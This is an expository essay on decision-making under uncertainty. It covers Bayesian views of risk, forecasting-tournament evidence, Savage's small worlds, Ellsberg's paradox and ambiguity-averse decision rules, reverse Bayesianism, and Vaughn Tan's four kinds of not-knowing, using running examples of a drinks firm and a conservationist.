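Many Bayesians accept that some probabilities deserve more trust than others, and deny only that there is a sharp line between risk and uncertainty. In *Risk and uncertainty*, a writer on the online forum LessWrong defends this view, arguing that such a line would require people to know some probabilities with certainty or to know nothing at all about others. The writer can find no example of either.

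The one-in-six chance that a fair die shows a six is the standard example of a known probability. Yet somebody may have swapped the die, or wear may have made it slightly uneven. The writer would still bet at one in six despite these doubts about the probability. People often treat the danger from a new virus as the opposite case, where the probability is unknown. The writer asks whether the virus is more likely to kill between zero and a million people, or between a trillion and a trillion and one million. Everybody can answer, because the second range exceeds the population of the Earth, so everybody knows something about how many people the virus might kill.

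The argument about the die is sound, but Knight had already granted that classes are never perfectly uniform. The argument about the virus shows less than it seems to, because knowing that a virus cannot kill a trillion people doesn't help a health minister who has to judge whether it will kill ten thousand or a hundred thousand.

The philosopher Dominic Roser, whom the writer quotes, has a better argument. He compares a policymaker who ignores poorly founded probabilities to a pilot with bad eyesight who closes her eyes. This is a strong objection to ignoring evidence, but the drinks firm ignores none by working with a range of 5% to 40%, since the range is all that its analysts gave it. Picking 18% would add something the analysts did not supply. The Bayesian has shown that people always have some evidence about the odds, but still needs Savage's postulate to get from that evidence to a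 single number.

### Two people who both say 50%

Critics often complain that a single probability hides how much evidence is behind it. Bayesians reply that the evidence shows up in how the probability would change, as it did with Keynes's two urns. Suppose the manufacturer asks two advisers how likely an extension is to succeed. One has studied 200 extensions, of which 100 succeeded. The other has studied none and thinks every success rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. Both say 50%. If both then learn that eight of ten more extensions succeeded, the first adviser's estimate rises to about 51% and the second's to 75%.

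| | Before | After eight successes in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser who has studied 200 | 50% | 51% |
| Adviser who has studied none | 50% | 75% |

The advisers differ in how they spread their belief over the possible success rates. The first, if equally open-minded before studying the 200, is now about 95% sure that the rate lies between 43% and 57%. The second has only the ten new cases to go on, so the second's estimate moves most of the way to the success rate in those ten.

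Bayesians can say much the same about an event that will happen only once. The LessWrong writer takes an example from Nate Soares, who has written essays on the subject. Soares may say today that there is a 50% chance that a cure for Alzheimer's disease will exist in seventy years, and expect to hold a very different number in 35 years, after events that nobody now foresees. He can't say whether the number will rise or fall, because if he expected it to rise he should raise it now.

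How far new evidence could move a probability affects whether people should collect more of it. The manufacturer will gain $1 million if the extension succeeds and lose $1 million if it fails, so at 50% the expected value of building is zero. Suppose a market survey would move the probability to either 90% or 10%, with equal chances. At 90% he builds and expects to gain $800,000, and at 10% he stays out and loses nothing, so the survey is worth $400,000 before he knows its result. If the probability is so well founded that the survey could move it only to 52% or 48%, the survey is worth $20,000. Keynes could hardly think of a clear case in which the weight of evidence affects what people should do, but deciding whether to pay for a survey looks like one. The example also suggests that people should stop collecting evidence when the next piece would cost more than it is worth.

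The calculation assumes that the manufacturer can judge beforehand how much a survey might change his mind, and that judgement may be poor. When there is nothing left to learn before the decision, a Bayesian treats a 50% based on little evidence the same as one based on a lot. Knight conceded this for cases where only one decision is at stake. People who think that weak evidence still justifies extra caution in such cases need a different rule for choosing.

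### Forecasts of events that happen once

None of this shows that subjective probabilities are any good, since a coherent number could still be noise. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) trace the doubt that people can give probabilities to unique events back to both John Stuart Mill and Keynes. In a passage the LessWrong writer quotes, the psychologist Philip Tetlock describes testing that doubt by collecting hundreds of events that clever people called unique and checking how forecasters did on the whole set. He found that the best forecasters' probabilities fairly closely matched how often the events happened.

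Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, asked how precise such numbers can be before the extra detail becomes meaningless. They used data from a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Its questions included whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a certain date and how fast China's economy would grow in a given quarter. The data covered 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 volunteers on 380 yes-or-no questions. The organisers randomly assigned people to work alone or in teams, and gave some of them an hour's training. Each year they named the top 2% "superforecasters". This group generally stayed ahead in later years, so its success was not just luck.

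Friedman and colleagues rounded every forecast to the middle of a broader category and compared the Brier scores before and after. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. With three categories, for example, every forecast above 67% became 83.3%, roughly what a reader learns from the words "high confidence". If the detail were noise, rounding should not worsen the scores, and it might improve them by making overconfident forecasts less extreme.

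| Forecasters | Average score | Seven categories | Three categories | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, alone | 0.189 | 0.2% worse | 3.6% worse | 9.9% worse |
| Trained, in teams | 0.136 | 2.4% worse | 11.0% worse | 30.1% worse |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 10.2% worse | 54.7% worse | 141.7% worse |
| Everyone | 0.153 | 1.2% worse | 7.3% worse | 22.1% worse |

The last three columns give the median change across questions. The large percentages for superforecasters partly reflect how small their errors were, since a score that rises from 0.01 to 0.03 is 200% worse but still very good. Much of their loss in accuracy came near the ends of the scale, where they could tell a 2% chance from a 10% chance. Around even odds, rounding to seven categories made their scores only about 1% worse. For untrained people working alone, rounding to seven categories lost almost none of the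 information in their forecasts.

The forecasts therefore carried some information. By a deliberately cautious test, the average superforecaster could reliably distinguish about eleven levels of probability, too few to tell 70% from 71%. Training, teamwork and practice were associated with finer distinctions, while education and numeracy made no detectable difference once the researchers allowed for overall skill. These results count against the strong claim that people can say nothing numerical about events that belong to no natural class. The forecasters' judgements could themselves be grouped into a class and checked against outcomes, as Knight had half expected.

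This evidence covers only the kinds of questions the tournament asked. On average, people made their forecasts 76 days before a question closed. Friedman and colleagues found the same pattern at longer and shorter horizons within the tournament, but say they can't tell from this whether it holds for forecasts several years ahead. Forecasts like Keynes's example, the price of copper in twenty years, therefore remain untested. The organisers also had to word every question precisely enough for a judge to settle it. That gave forecasters a complete list of answers, yes and no, so they didn't have to work out what might happen. When someone has no record of past forecasts, other people can't tell whether that person's 70% is as reliable as a superforecaster's or only as reliable as a beginner's.

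### Savage's small worlds

Savage's theory also starts from a complete list. He illustrates it with a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten.

| Action | The egg is good | The egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelette | No omelette, five good eggs wasted |
| Break it into a saucer first | Six-egg omelette, a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelette, a saucer to wash |
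| Throw it away | Five-egg omelette, one good egg wasted | Five-egg omelette |

For Savage, an action is a row of this table, a rule that assigns one result to each possible state of the world. If the cook isn't sure whether one rotten egg spoils an omelette, Savage adds columns, making four states instead of two. He thought this remedy was completely general, and it does work for any doubt the cook can put into words.

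Savage knew that nobody could draw up the full table for a real life. He called the principle behind it "Look before you leap" and contrasted it with the proverb that you can cross a bridge when you come to it. Taken to its extreme, looking before leaping would mean choosing now, in every detail, a policy for the rest of one's life. He called that "utterly ridiculous" and said people can't even plan a picnic or play a game of chess that way. They can instead pick out a "small world", a problem narrow enough for the table to be complete, and apply the theory there. He could give no rule for choosing one and suspected that it was a matter of judgement and experience, though he thought people in practice largely agreed.

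He did say that a small world should ignore some distinctions between the states of a larger one without leaving any states out. The conservationist's table seems to meet that standard, because the moth must either eat the cactus or not. But the table puts a moth that eats only cactus in the same column as a moth that also eats native plants, and gives both the same value.

According to the LessWrong writer, Soares replies that sensible Bayesians know they can't list every hypothesis. They reserve a good deal of probability for "something I haven't thought of" and welcome anything that lengthens the list. This is good advice, but the extra column still needs a value, as the manufacturer's 5% for "something else" did. The LessWrong writer allows that people may be unable to estimate a probability for something they haven't thought of, but regards that as a separate problem from whether risk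 and uncertainty differ in kind.

The economist Ken Binmore considers this the main problem. In *Making decisions in large worlds*, he uses Savage's proverbs as definitions: a small world is one in which people can always look before they leap, and a large world has some bridges that they can't cross until they come to them. In *Rational Decisions* (2009), he concludes that Bayesian decision theory is unsuited to the large worlds of scientific discovery and macroeconomics. Savage didn't go quite that far. He ridiculed planning a whole life in advance, and recommended carving small worlds out of large ones and using the theory inside them. But he left the choice of small world to judgement, and if the conservationist chooses badly, she will still pass every test of consistency that he devised.

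## Decision rules for unknown odds and unlisted possibilities

Savage defended his postulates as rules people would want to follow after thinking about them. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), the American economist Daniel Ellsberg described a simple gamble in which many people choose to break the rules even after thinking about them. Followers of Knight have since used his example to argue for theories of choice that do not assign each event a single probability.

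### Ellsberg's urn

An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in a proportion that the player doesn't know. Somebody will draw one ball at random. The player first chooses between winning £90 if the ball is red and winning £90 if it is black. The player then makes another choice about the same urn, between winning £90 if the ball is red or yellow and winning £90 if it is black or yellow. (Ellsberg's prize was $100, but with £90 and 90 balls, each winning ball adds exactly £1 to the expected value of a bet.)

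| Bet | Winning balls | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 30 | £30 |
| Black | 0 to 60 | £0 to £60 |
| Red or yellow | 30 to 90 | £30 to £90 |
| Black or yellow | 60 | £60 |

Ellsberg reported that people very often prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, and also prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". In both cases they take the bet whose odds they know.

No set of probabilities fits this pair of choices. If the chances of red, black and yellow are r, b and y, someone who wants the larger chance of the prize picks red over black only if r is greater than b. The same person picks the bet on black or yellow over the bet on red or yellow only if b + y is greater than r + y, which means b is greater than r. How much the player values money makes no difference, because every bet pays either the prize or nothing.

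The choices break Savage's sure-thing principle, a postulate under which a case where two actions have the same result should not affect the choice between them. The bets in the second choice are the bets in the first with a £90 prize for yellow added to each. Since both bets win if the ball is yellow, the player is still choosing between red and black, and seems to have no reason to switch colours.

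Ellsberg also described a simpler version with two urns, one holding 50 red and 50 black balls and the other holding 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio. Most people didn't mind which colour they bet on in either urn, but for both colours they preferred to draw from the urn with the known ratio. Ellsberg later discovered that Knight had imagined the same comparison. Knight had thought that a person who didn't know the ratio would have to treat the colours as equally likely when betting, which is in line with his concession about single decisions.

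Ellsberg put these questions to some leading decision theorists of the day and let them reconsider their answers in light of the postulates. The economists Paul Samuelson and Gerard Debreu kept to the postulates. Others broke them "cheerfully, even with gusto", and the statistician Howard Raiffa broke them and felt guilty. Savage himself was still breaking them when Ellsberg last tested him. These were informal conversations about imaginary money, so they are weak evidence of how common the pattern is. They are better evidence against Savage's defence of his postulates, which appealed to what reasonable people want after reflection.

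### Judging an action by its worst odds

Ellsberg thought that people consider how good their information is, as well as how good each result is and how likely it seems. The quality of the information depends on how much there is, how reliable it is and whether the sources agree. He called the problem of poor information "ambiguity". His examples included the results of research and development and the tactics of an unfamiliar opponent. He noted that a person may have plenty of information about such things and still face a lot of ambiguity if the information conflicts.

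An older rule, to pick the action whose worst result is least bad, can't explain which bets people choose in the urn problem, because the worst result of every bet is winning nothing. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler 1986, journal version 1989) applies the same caution to the probabilities. The player considers a set of probabilities, works out each bet's expected value under every one of them, and judges the bet by the lowest.

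If the player treats every mixture of black and yellow balls as possible, a bet on red is worth £30 and a bet on black is worth £0, because there may be no black balls. A bet on red or yellow is worth £30, because there may be no yellow balls, and a bet on black or yellow is worth £60. The rule therefore recommends the pair of choices that Savage's theory forbids. Adding a prize for yellow changes the player's preference because it makes the odds of the bet on black known and the odds of the bet on red unknown.

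Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that people choose by this rule if and only if their preferences satisfy certain conditions. Most are standard, including Savage's requirement that people can rank any two actions. They replaced his sure-thing principle with a weaker condition, that mixing two actions with the same sure result should not reverse the choice between them. They also added a condition about hedging, that if a person likes two actions equally, a mixture of them must be at least as good. Suppose the player tosses a coin to decide whether to bet on black or on yellow. Either bet alone might be worthless, but tossing the coin gives a one-in-three chance of winning whatever the mixture of balls, so it is worth £30.

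In this theorem the set of probabilities comes from the person's choices, as Savage's single probability did. When the rule is applied, the set can also come from evidence. The drinks firm's analysts put the chance of a sugar shortfall between 5% and 40%. Going without the reserve therefore has a worst-case expected loss of $800,000, compared with $244,000 for buying it, so the firm buys it. It would do the same if the range ran from 0.1% to 13%, because the rule depends only on the unfavourable end of the range.

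That feature can lead to silly choices. If the urn held one red ball and 89 that were black or yellow, a player who allowed every mixture would value red at £1 and black at £0, and would bet on the single red ball. Ellsberg had proposed a milder rule that avoids this. The player averages the worst-case value with the value on a best estimate, giving more weight to the estimate the more confident they are in it. If the best estimate is equal numbers of black and yellow, and the player weights the two values equally, then with thirty red balls black is worth £15 and the player still prefers red at £30. With one red ball, black is worth £22.25 and the player chooses it. Ellsberg described people who follow this rule as acting as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than they really think. But the rule requires another number, the person's confidence, and provides no way to check it.

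### Staying put unless every probability agrees

A person can keep a range of probabilities without judging actions by the worst of them. Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, a paper he first circulated in 1986, drops Savage's requirement that people can rank any two actions. One action is better than another only if it has the higher expected value under every probability in the range. A person sticks with the status quo, meaning whatever they were already doing or planning to do, unless an alternative is better in this sense. Bewley calls this inertia.

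Under this rule, a drinks firm with no reserve would not buy one, because buying would be a mistake if the chance of a shortfall were only 5%. A firm that had already arranged a reserve and could cancel for a full refund would keep it, because cancelling would be a mistake if the chance were 40%. Two firms with identical evidence can therefore act differently permanently because only one of them began with a reserve. If the range ran from 15% to 40%, both would end up with a reserve. In Ellsberg's urn, the rule gives no answer to a player who has to choose between red and black and does not already hold one of the bets.

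Bewley accepted that this vagueness might look like a defect, but thought it might be realistic. He was interested in why people who disagree so seldom bet with each other. If one Bayesian puts the chance of a shortfall at 20% and another at 45%, both should welcome a deal in which the second pays the first 30p for a ticket that pays £1 if a shortfall occurs. Such bets are rare outside casinos and racetracks. On Bewley's theory, someone whose range is 5% to 40% and someone whose range is 30% to 60% would not bet with each other at any price, because their ranges overlap. Economists can also explain the rarity of such bets by supposing that each side suspects the other of knowing more, so it doesn't settle whether people hold ranges.

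Critics usually object that people who can't rank every pair of actions might trade in a circle and lose a little each time. Inertia prevents this, since a person who moves only to something better under every probability they consider never returns to where they began. Bewley claimed that reason permits inertia, not that it requires it. His own example shows how inertia can lead to a worse choice. Someone borrows against next year's uncertain income without considering that an insurer might offer cover in the meantime. When the offer comes, buying the insurance is not better under every probability, so they refuse it. Yet a plan made at the start, to borrow slightly more and take the insurance if it was offered, would have been better under every probability. Inertia is easier to defend when a person could not have thought of a possibility than when they neglected it.

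### How many people choose this way, and whether they are wrong

*A Test of Mechanical Ambiguity* (Oechssler and Roomets, 2014) surveys 40 experimental studies of Ellsberg's problems, in which slightly more than half of the subjects, on average, avoided the bets with unknown odds. Any theory that treats aversion to ambiguity as the normal response also has to explain the nearly half who did something else.

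Some subjects may avoid the unknown odds because they suspect the experimenter of rigging the urn. Oechssler and Roomets therefore ran an experiment with a mechanical device whose odds neither they nor the subjects knew. They found ambiguity aversion at the low end of the range from earlier studies. Suspicion may explain part of the effect, but they also changed the design in other ways, such as having each subject make only one decision.

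Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve (2012), in *How much ambiguity aversion?*, measured how strong ambiguity aversion is. They looked for the chance of drawing a red ball at which subjects were indifferent between betting on red, with known odds, and betting on black, with unknown odds. Someone who treats black and yellow as equally likely should be indifferent when a third of the balls are red, while someone who uses the strict worst-case rule should prefer red however few red balls there are. Treating the unknown colours as equally likely predicted the choices better than the rival rules, and aversion to ambiguity was a secondary effect. Most people are therefore less cautious than the strict worst-case rule implies. Trautmann and van de Kuilen's review chapter, *Ambiguity attitudes*, describes only limited evidence linking people's choices in these experiments to their decisions in the field.

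Raiffa tried to show that this common way of choosing is a mistake. Suppose one player tosses a coin and takes the popular bets, red on heads and black or yellow on tails. Another takes the unpopular ones, black on heads and red or yellow on tails. Whichever ball is drawn, each player wins on exactly one side of the coin, so both have a 50% chance. Raiffa thought that anyone who prefers both popular bets should also prefer a coin toss between them to a coin toss between the unpopular ones, yet the two tosses offer the same chance of winning. Ellsberg replied, with some justification, that the coin changes the problem. The player with the unpopular bets has hedged one against the other, which a person offered only one of them cannot do.

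Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) made a more damaging objection in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*. They argued that anyone who accepts Ellsberg's choices as rational must also accept behaviour that most economists would call absurd, such as avoiding information and paying attention to irrelevant sunk costs. The urn can illustrate why someone would avoid information. Suppose a player who follows the worst-case rule must choose between a bet on red or yellow and a bet on black or yellow, but can first hear, for free, whether the ball is yellow. If it is, she wins either way. If it isn't, she has to choose between red and black. The chance of red is now between a third and 100%, and the chance of black is between zero and two thirds, so she picks red. If she listens, she therefore ends up with the bet on red or yellow, which she values at £30 beforehand. If she refuses, she can bet on black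 or yellow, which she values at £60, so she would pay up to £30 not to hear whether the ball is yellow.

She could avoid this by resolving to choose black whatever she hears. But a player who never stood to win on yellow would choose red after hearing the same news. The two would face the same choice with the same information, and would choose differently only because one of them once had a chance at a prize that nobody can now win. Under Bewley's rule she would still choose black, because black was her plan and red is not better on every probability. To Al-Najjar and Weinstein, this looks like basing the choice on a sunk cost.

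Al-Najjar and Weinstein explain the choices people make in Ellsberg's problem as a sensible habit misapplied. In ordinary life, people who offer bets on unknown odds have often arranged the odds in their own favour, so it is reasonable to be wary. Subjects bring this wariness into laboratories where nobody is cheating them. The experiment with the mechanical device gives this explanation some support.

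The journal Economics and Philosophy (2009) printed several replies alongside the critique. Gilboa and Schmeidler, writing with Andrew Postlewaite, argued that someone with no good reason to choose one probability over another may be more rational to admit it than to pretend. Sujoy Mukerji thought the case for caution should rest on real decisions, where people have better reasons for it than they do with the urn. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, conceded the most, agreeing that existing theories had failed to show that Ellsberg's choices were rational. He proposed that people should seek actions that hold up well across the range of probabilities, instead of avoiding ambiguity as such. He argued that this may legitimately break the usual rules of consistency, because which action holds up best depends on the other options available.

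In their *Rejoinder*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein credited Bewley, Gilboa and Schmeidler with exposing a weakness in Bayesian theory: it doesn't explain what makes a belief reasonable or how people should form one. The two sides are closer than they first appear. The example of the unwelcome news counts heavily against using the worst-case rule for a series of linked decisions, but it doesn't help the drinks firm choose a number between 5% and 40%.

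### Outcomes that nobody listed

All of these rules assume that the list of outcomes is complete. Ellsberg's player doesn't know how many balls are yellow but knows that none is green. In *Investing in the Unknown and Unknowable* (2006), the economist Richard Zeckhauser uses "ignorance" for not knowing even the possible states of the world, which decision theorists call unawareness. In a passage that 25iq's *Risk, Uncertainty and Ignorance in Investing and Business* (2018) quotes, he considers ignorance more important than risk, partly because it tends to involve highly consequential outcomes. He sees no sensible way to assign probabilities to states that nobody has identified.

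Zeckhauser still thinks that people can act well in such conditions. His examples include the economist David Ricardo, who made a fortune buying British government bonds just before the battle of Waterloo, and Warren Buffett, who sold earthquake insurance to a Californian state authority. These are odd examples of ignorance, because everybody knew that Britain might win or lose the battle and that there might be an earthquake. The investors mainly lacked good odds. They are also famous because they succeeded, and any test of Zeckhauser's claim would need to include equally bold investors who lost.

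Economists have made more progress on what to do after somebody notices a missing outcome. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed that discovering a new outcome should leave the ratios between the old probabilities unchanged. A Bayesian who learns that one outcome is impossible raises the probabilities of the others in proportion. Karni and Vierø do the reverse, lowering all the old probabilities in proportion to make room for the new outcome.

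Suppose the conservationist thinks that the moths will either settle on the cactus (70%) or die out (30%). She scores settling on the cactus at 100, dying out at −20, and continuing to pull up the plants by hand at 40. Releasing the moths has an expected value of 64, so she plans to release them. She then realises that the moths might settle on native plants instead of the cactus, an outcome she scores at −200.

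| | Before the discovery | New outcome gets 5% | New outcome gets 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moths settle on the cactus | 70% | 66.5% | 56% |
| Moths die out | 30% | 28.5% | 24% |
| Moths settle on native plants | not listed | 5% | 20% |
| Expected value of releasing them | 64 | 50.8 | 11.2 |

The ratio of the old probabilities is 7 to 3 in every column, as the rule requires. But she should release the moths at 5% and keep pulling up plants at 20%. The switch comes at about 9%, and the rule doesn't determine whether the figure is above or below that. She has to judge this herself, or find out by trying a few moths in the glasshouse. If she can say only that the figure lies between 5% and 20%, she needs the rules for unknown odds again. Under the worst-case rule, she should not release the moths. Bewley's rule gives the same answer if she already pulls up plants.

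Keeping the ratios also goes wrong if she treats a new version of an old outcome as a separate outcome. Suppose she realises instead that the moths might eat both the cactus and the native plants. If she gives this its own 20% and shrinks the other chances in proportion, the chance that the moths eat the cactus rises from 70% to 76% (56% plus 20%). But thinking of a harmful side effect shouldn't make the moths likelier to succeed. She should divide the original 70% between moths that eat only cactus and moths that eat both, and leave the 30% alone. Philosophers disagree about whether the ratio rule is sound in general, and Steele and Stefánsson are among its critics.

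How she makes the discovery may also matter. If she learns about the native plants from a report that the moth has flourished in every country it has reached, she has also learned that it is unlikely to die out, so the old 7 to 3 is out of date. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) extended the theory to the extreme case, in which the discovery shows that something on the old list can't happen.

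None of this helps the conservationist before the discovery, when she can only suspect that something is missing. Karni and Vierø (2016) modelled people who expect to learn of consequences that they cannot yet imagine. Such a person acts as if they had a probability of making a discovery and a score for whatever it turns out to be, and both figures are inferred from their choices. The model describes a person's caution but doesn't prescribe how cautious to be. The conservationist can still use it to compare her options. If she puts 10% on an unknown outcome, releasing the moths is better than pulling up plants by hand unless she scores that outcome below −176, which on her scale is nearly as bad as moths settling on native plants.

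The worst-case rule doesn't help her in this way, because there is no limit to how bad an unimagined outcome could be. Pulling up plants may have unimagined consequences too, so she can't use the rule to justify even that. Under Bewley's rule she should pull them up, as long as she allows a large enough chance of something very bad that she hasn't thought of. If Australians had reasoned this way in the 1920s, they would have rejected the imported pest controls that turned out badly, but also the moth that wiped out the prickly pear.

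## Tan's four kinds of not-knowing and the experiments that suit each

Decision rules can make the conservationist more cautious about possibilities she hasn't thought of, but she can't use them to discover that the moths might eat native plants, or that a targeted chemical might work better than moths. Vaughn Tan's work is mainly about how people make such discoveries. He recommends working out which part of a decision problem is missing, then looking for it in a way that suits that part.

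### Watching chefs invent

Tan has a doctorate in organisational behaviour and sociology from Harvard and used to work at Google, according to SCAI's *Vaughn Tan* (2023), a profile for a Singapore conference on artificial intelligence. In *Introducing not-knowing* (2023), he says he trained as an organisational ethnographer, someone who studies how people work by observing them for long periods. He spent almost a decade researching and writing *The Uncertainty Mindset*, including many years with teams of chefs whose job was to come up with new ideas in food.

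A chef inventing a dish can't work out its odds of success, because nobody yet knows what the dish will be. Tan argues that teams adapt and innovate better if they admit this instead of planning as though they could predict the result. The teams he describes left people's roles open, so a newcomer and the team worked out the newcomer's job together. They set goals that gave a direction without fixing what they had to produce. They also took on projects they did not yet know how to complete, which Tan calls "desperation by design". The aim was to create enough fear to break people's habits without making them panic.

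Observing teams for years can reveal things a survey would miss, such as how a newcomer's job takes shape over several months. But Tan chose some of the best teams in the world, so his study would not include a team that had open roles and goals and failed. It therefore can't show that open roles and goals make a team more inventive.

Tan's own account of modern cooking is a reason for caution, because it suggests that the kitchens he watched owed some of their success to conditions unrelated to how they hired people or set goals. He thinks the work of chefs who invested in research, such as Heston Blumenthal and Ferran Adrià, was necessary for the new style of high-end food often credited to them, but not enough. He also points to new tastemakers, networks of chefs on social media, shared sources of technical knowledge and growing competition to be distinctive. In addition, a failed dish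 costs little, so the same methods may suit a kitchen better than a business whose failures are expensive.

### Four things that can be missing

In the book, Tan followed Knight in treating uncertainty as one thing, distinct from risk. By the end of the first draft he suspected that this was incomplete, but he had put so many years into the book that he finished it anyway and sent it to the publisher in 2019.

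The pandemic convinced Tan that there were at least four kinds of not-knowing besides formal risk, an idea he developed in essays and fourteen monthly public discussions. In 2020, people described many questions as uncertain, including how well the new mRNA vaccines would work and whether it was worth shutting down whole economies for months to reduce infections. Researchers could run trials to find out how well the vaccines worked, but no trial could settle the question about lockdowns, because people who agreed on how many infections a lockdown would prevent might still disagree about whether that justified it.

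Tan's four kinds of not-knowing match the four parts of a decision problem. People may not know what they could do, what could result, how their actions connect to the results, or how much the results are worth. In mid-2023 Tan used Knight's term "true uncertainty" for only part of the not-knowing that isn't risk. *Not-knowing discussion #11* (2023), a summary of that November's meeting, uses it for all four kinds together.

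Not-knowing about actions arises because people don't know everything their technology allows them to do. Tan uses "technology" broadly, to include ways of handling ideas as well as physical objects. A new technology has uses that nobody has found yet, and an old one may too, as when doctors discover that a drug for one disease also helps with another.

For Tan, not-knowing about outcomes depends on whether people can imagine an outcome and whether current technology could produce it. A school system that teaches mathematics unusually well may already exist in a neighbouring country, where officials can go and look at it. In 1940, when telephones were fixed to a network of wires, shopping on a mobile phone was neither possible nor imagined. Some outcomes are happening before anyone recognises them, such as the falling soil fertility that followed the intensive farming of the mid-20th century.

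Tan lists five sources of causal not-knowing, which is his term for not understanding how actions and outcomes are connected.

| Why the connection is unclear | Tan's example |
|---|---|
| Nobody knows how often the action produces the outcome | A lawsuit in a new area of law, with few precedents |
| The action has effects that nobody has found yet | The insecticide DDT, which controlled mosquitoes but also harmed birds |
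| Nobody has imagined the outcome, so nobody has looked for what would cause it | Shopping by mobile phone, as seen from 1940 |
| Several causes work together, and people notice only some of them | The rise of inventive cooking |
| The outcome comes and goes without a pattern | Software that crashes unpredictably |

Tan began with five sources of not-knowing about values, and the people at the August 2023 meeting added two more. According to *Not-knowing discussion #8* (2023), people can differ over the size of something measurable, how much they care about it, what they would give up to get it, and whether they say in public what they think in private. Over time, the thing being valued may become scarcer, social norms may shift, and a person's own tastes may change.

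The group's example was a supporter of fracking, the extraction of oil or gas by fracturing rock, who moves to a town with a fracking operation. The supporter meets people whose groundwater the operation has contaminated, including a family whose son has fallen ill, and comes to oppose fracking. The residents then sue, and a court shuts the operation down, valuing their health above the oil.

### How one gap opens another

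Tan argues that the four kinds of not-knowing trigger one another, like a fountain that keeps running once its pump has been primed. His example, which he says is loosely the story of Moderna, is a start-up that competes with large drug companies. At a time when the vast majority of drugs are small molecules or proteins, the start-up decides to develop drugs from RNA, the molecule that carries genetic instructions to the parts of a cell that make proteins.

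A company that tries a new way of making drugs first opens a gap in its knowledge of actions, because nobody knows what the method can do. If the method works, it may reach parts of the body's chemistry that other drugs can't, so the company no longer knows which diseases it could treat. The method may be more or less reliable than the old one, so past success rates of drug projects are a poor guide. It may even allow drugs made for a single patient, and nobody has yet decided what such a drug would be worth.

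Tan thinks firms should sometimes open such gaps on purpose, because a firm that is comfortable with not-knowing gains an advantage over competitors that aren't. The example shows how this could happen, but Tan tells it already knowing that it ended in success. A start-up that opened the same gaps and then ran out of money would illustrate the fountain equally well, but it would make the strategy look foolish.

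The fountain can also start with values. In *River crossing*, Tan uses Scott Boorman's reading of the Vietnam War, in *The Protracted Game*, as a contest between people playing different games. The Americans played chess, seeking direct confrontation, while the Viet Cong played weiqi (the board game Go), in which players surround territory to win it. On this reading, the Americans misunderstood what their opponents counted as winning, so they misjudged what the Viet Cong might do next. Tan applies the idea to ten forecasts that he and an international group completed in 2025, about how the rules of geopolitics, money and media are splitting into many games. He says the forecasts describe changes already under way and are not predictions, which makes them hard to score.

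### A response for each kind

In Tan's scheme, people first ask whether they really know the odds and, if not, which of the four kinds of not-knowing they face. After acting, they check whether that diagnosis still holds, for example at review dates set beforehand. They also commit money in stages so that they can change course.

*Not-knowing discussion #12* (2024) summarizes what to do in between. For missing actions, Tan recommends a portfolio of many small experiments to explore "the space of possible actions". Each tests only whether something can be done, and they should differ from one another so that together they cover more of the space. The conservationist might try a chemical on one patch of prickly pear, goats on another and fire on a third. If she instead ran a dozen trials of the same moth at different densities, she would learn a lot about the moth but nothing about the other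 methods. Tan uses "experiment" loosely, and would include asking how farmers in other countries deal with the plant.

For missing outcomes, people again run a varied portfolio of small experiments, but they look for different results instead of different methods. The conservationist could put moths in glasshouses with different mixtures of plants and note everything that changes. Experiments don't help much with outcomes that nobody has imagined, so Tan also recommends speculative fiction and scenario planning, in which people work through detailed stories about the future.

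Tan says the search for actions partly resembles Monte Carlo methods, in which a computer estimates a quantity by running a calculation on many randomly chosen inputs. A programmer first specifies the range of inputs, and random sampling then covers it evenly. The conservationist has no such range, so she has to judge for herself whether goats and fire are different enough.

For causation, Tan separates connections that people can establish from those they can't. Conventional experiments suit the first kind. The conservationist could fence off twenty plots, release moths in ten chosen at random, and compare the cactus after a year. For connections that may never become clear, such as those behind many social problems, he recommends "stacking the deck", a phrase he borrows from the psychologist Richard Hackman. People take many actions that might each help, without trying to establish which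 of them does, and keep each one small to limit the damage from unexpected side effects. *Not-knowing discussion #7* (2023) adds that they need permission to fail and slack, meaning spare time, people and space.

This is sensible advice for someone who wants a result more than an explanation. But if the conservationist uses goats, fire and moths on every patch and the cactus disappears, she won't know which of them she can stop paying for. Small actions may also combine badly, since fire, for example, might kill the moths.

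Tan recommends argument, negotiation and imagination for not-knowing about values. One of his tools is to ask people which of two good things they would choose if they couldn't have both, which forces them to make trade-offs explicit. Another is to set a broader goal, which he calls "superordination". A firm could replace "sell $350,000 of widgets by the end of June" with a goal of selling enough widgets to check its production system and cost estimates without losing money. People with different ideas of success can all accept the broader goal.

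A broader goal may only postpone the quarrel. Suppose the firm sells $200,000 of widgets and makes a small profit. An engineer wants to spend that profit on another production run, a finance director wants to keep it, and both can say they are pursuing the agreed goal. Postponing the quarrel is useful if the result of the first run might change either of their minds.

### Experiments instead of bets

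The business writer Cedric Chin argues in Commoncog's *How to Run Smart Experiments When You Just Don't Know* that good entrepreneurs act first and then ask what else they could do, what outcomes are possible, what each outcome is worth, and what causes what. These questions match Tan's four kinds of not-knowing, but Chin calls his projects "bets", a word that Tan wants people to avoid.

According to a post on the Commoncog forum, Tan hates *Thinking in Bets*, by the former poker player Annie Duke, because it takes ideas that work for risk and applies them to uncertainty. Another member agreed, writing that "bets need defined parameters". A poker player knows which 52 cards are in the deck, the size of the stake and which hand beats which. The conservationist has no such rules. If she thinks of the moths as a bet on whether they eat the cactus, she is less likely to ask what else they might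 eat.

Even if we avoid the word "bet", we still have to choose which experiments to run. In Ramsey's broad sense, every small experiment is a bet. If the conservationist can afford ten trials and has thought of forty, she has to judge which are most promising, and she risks the cost of the ones she picks.

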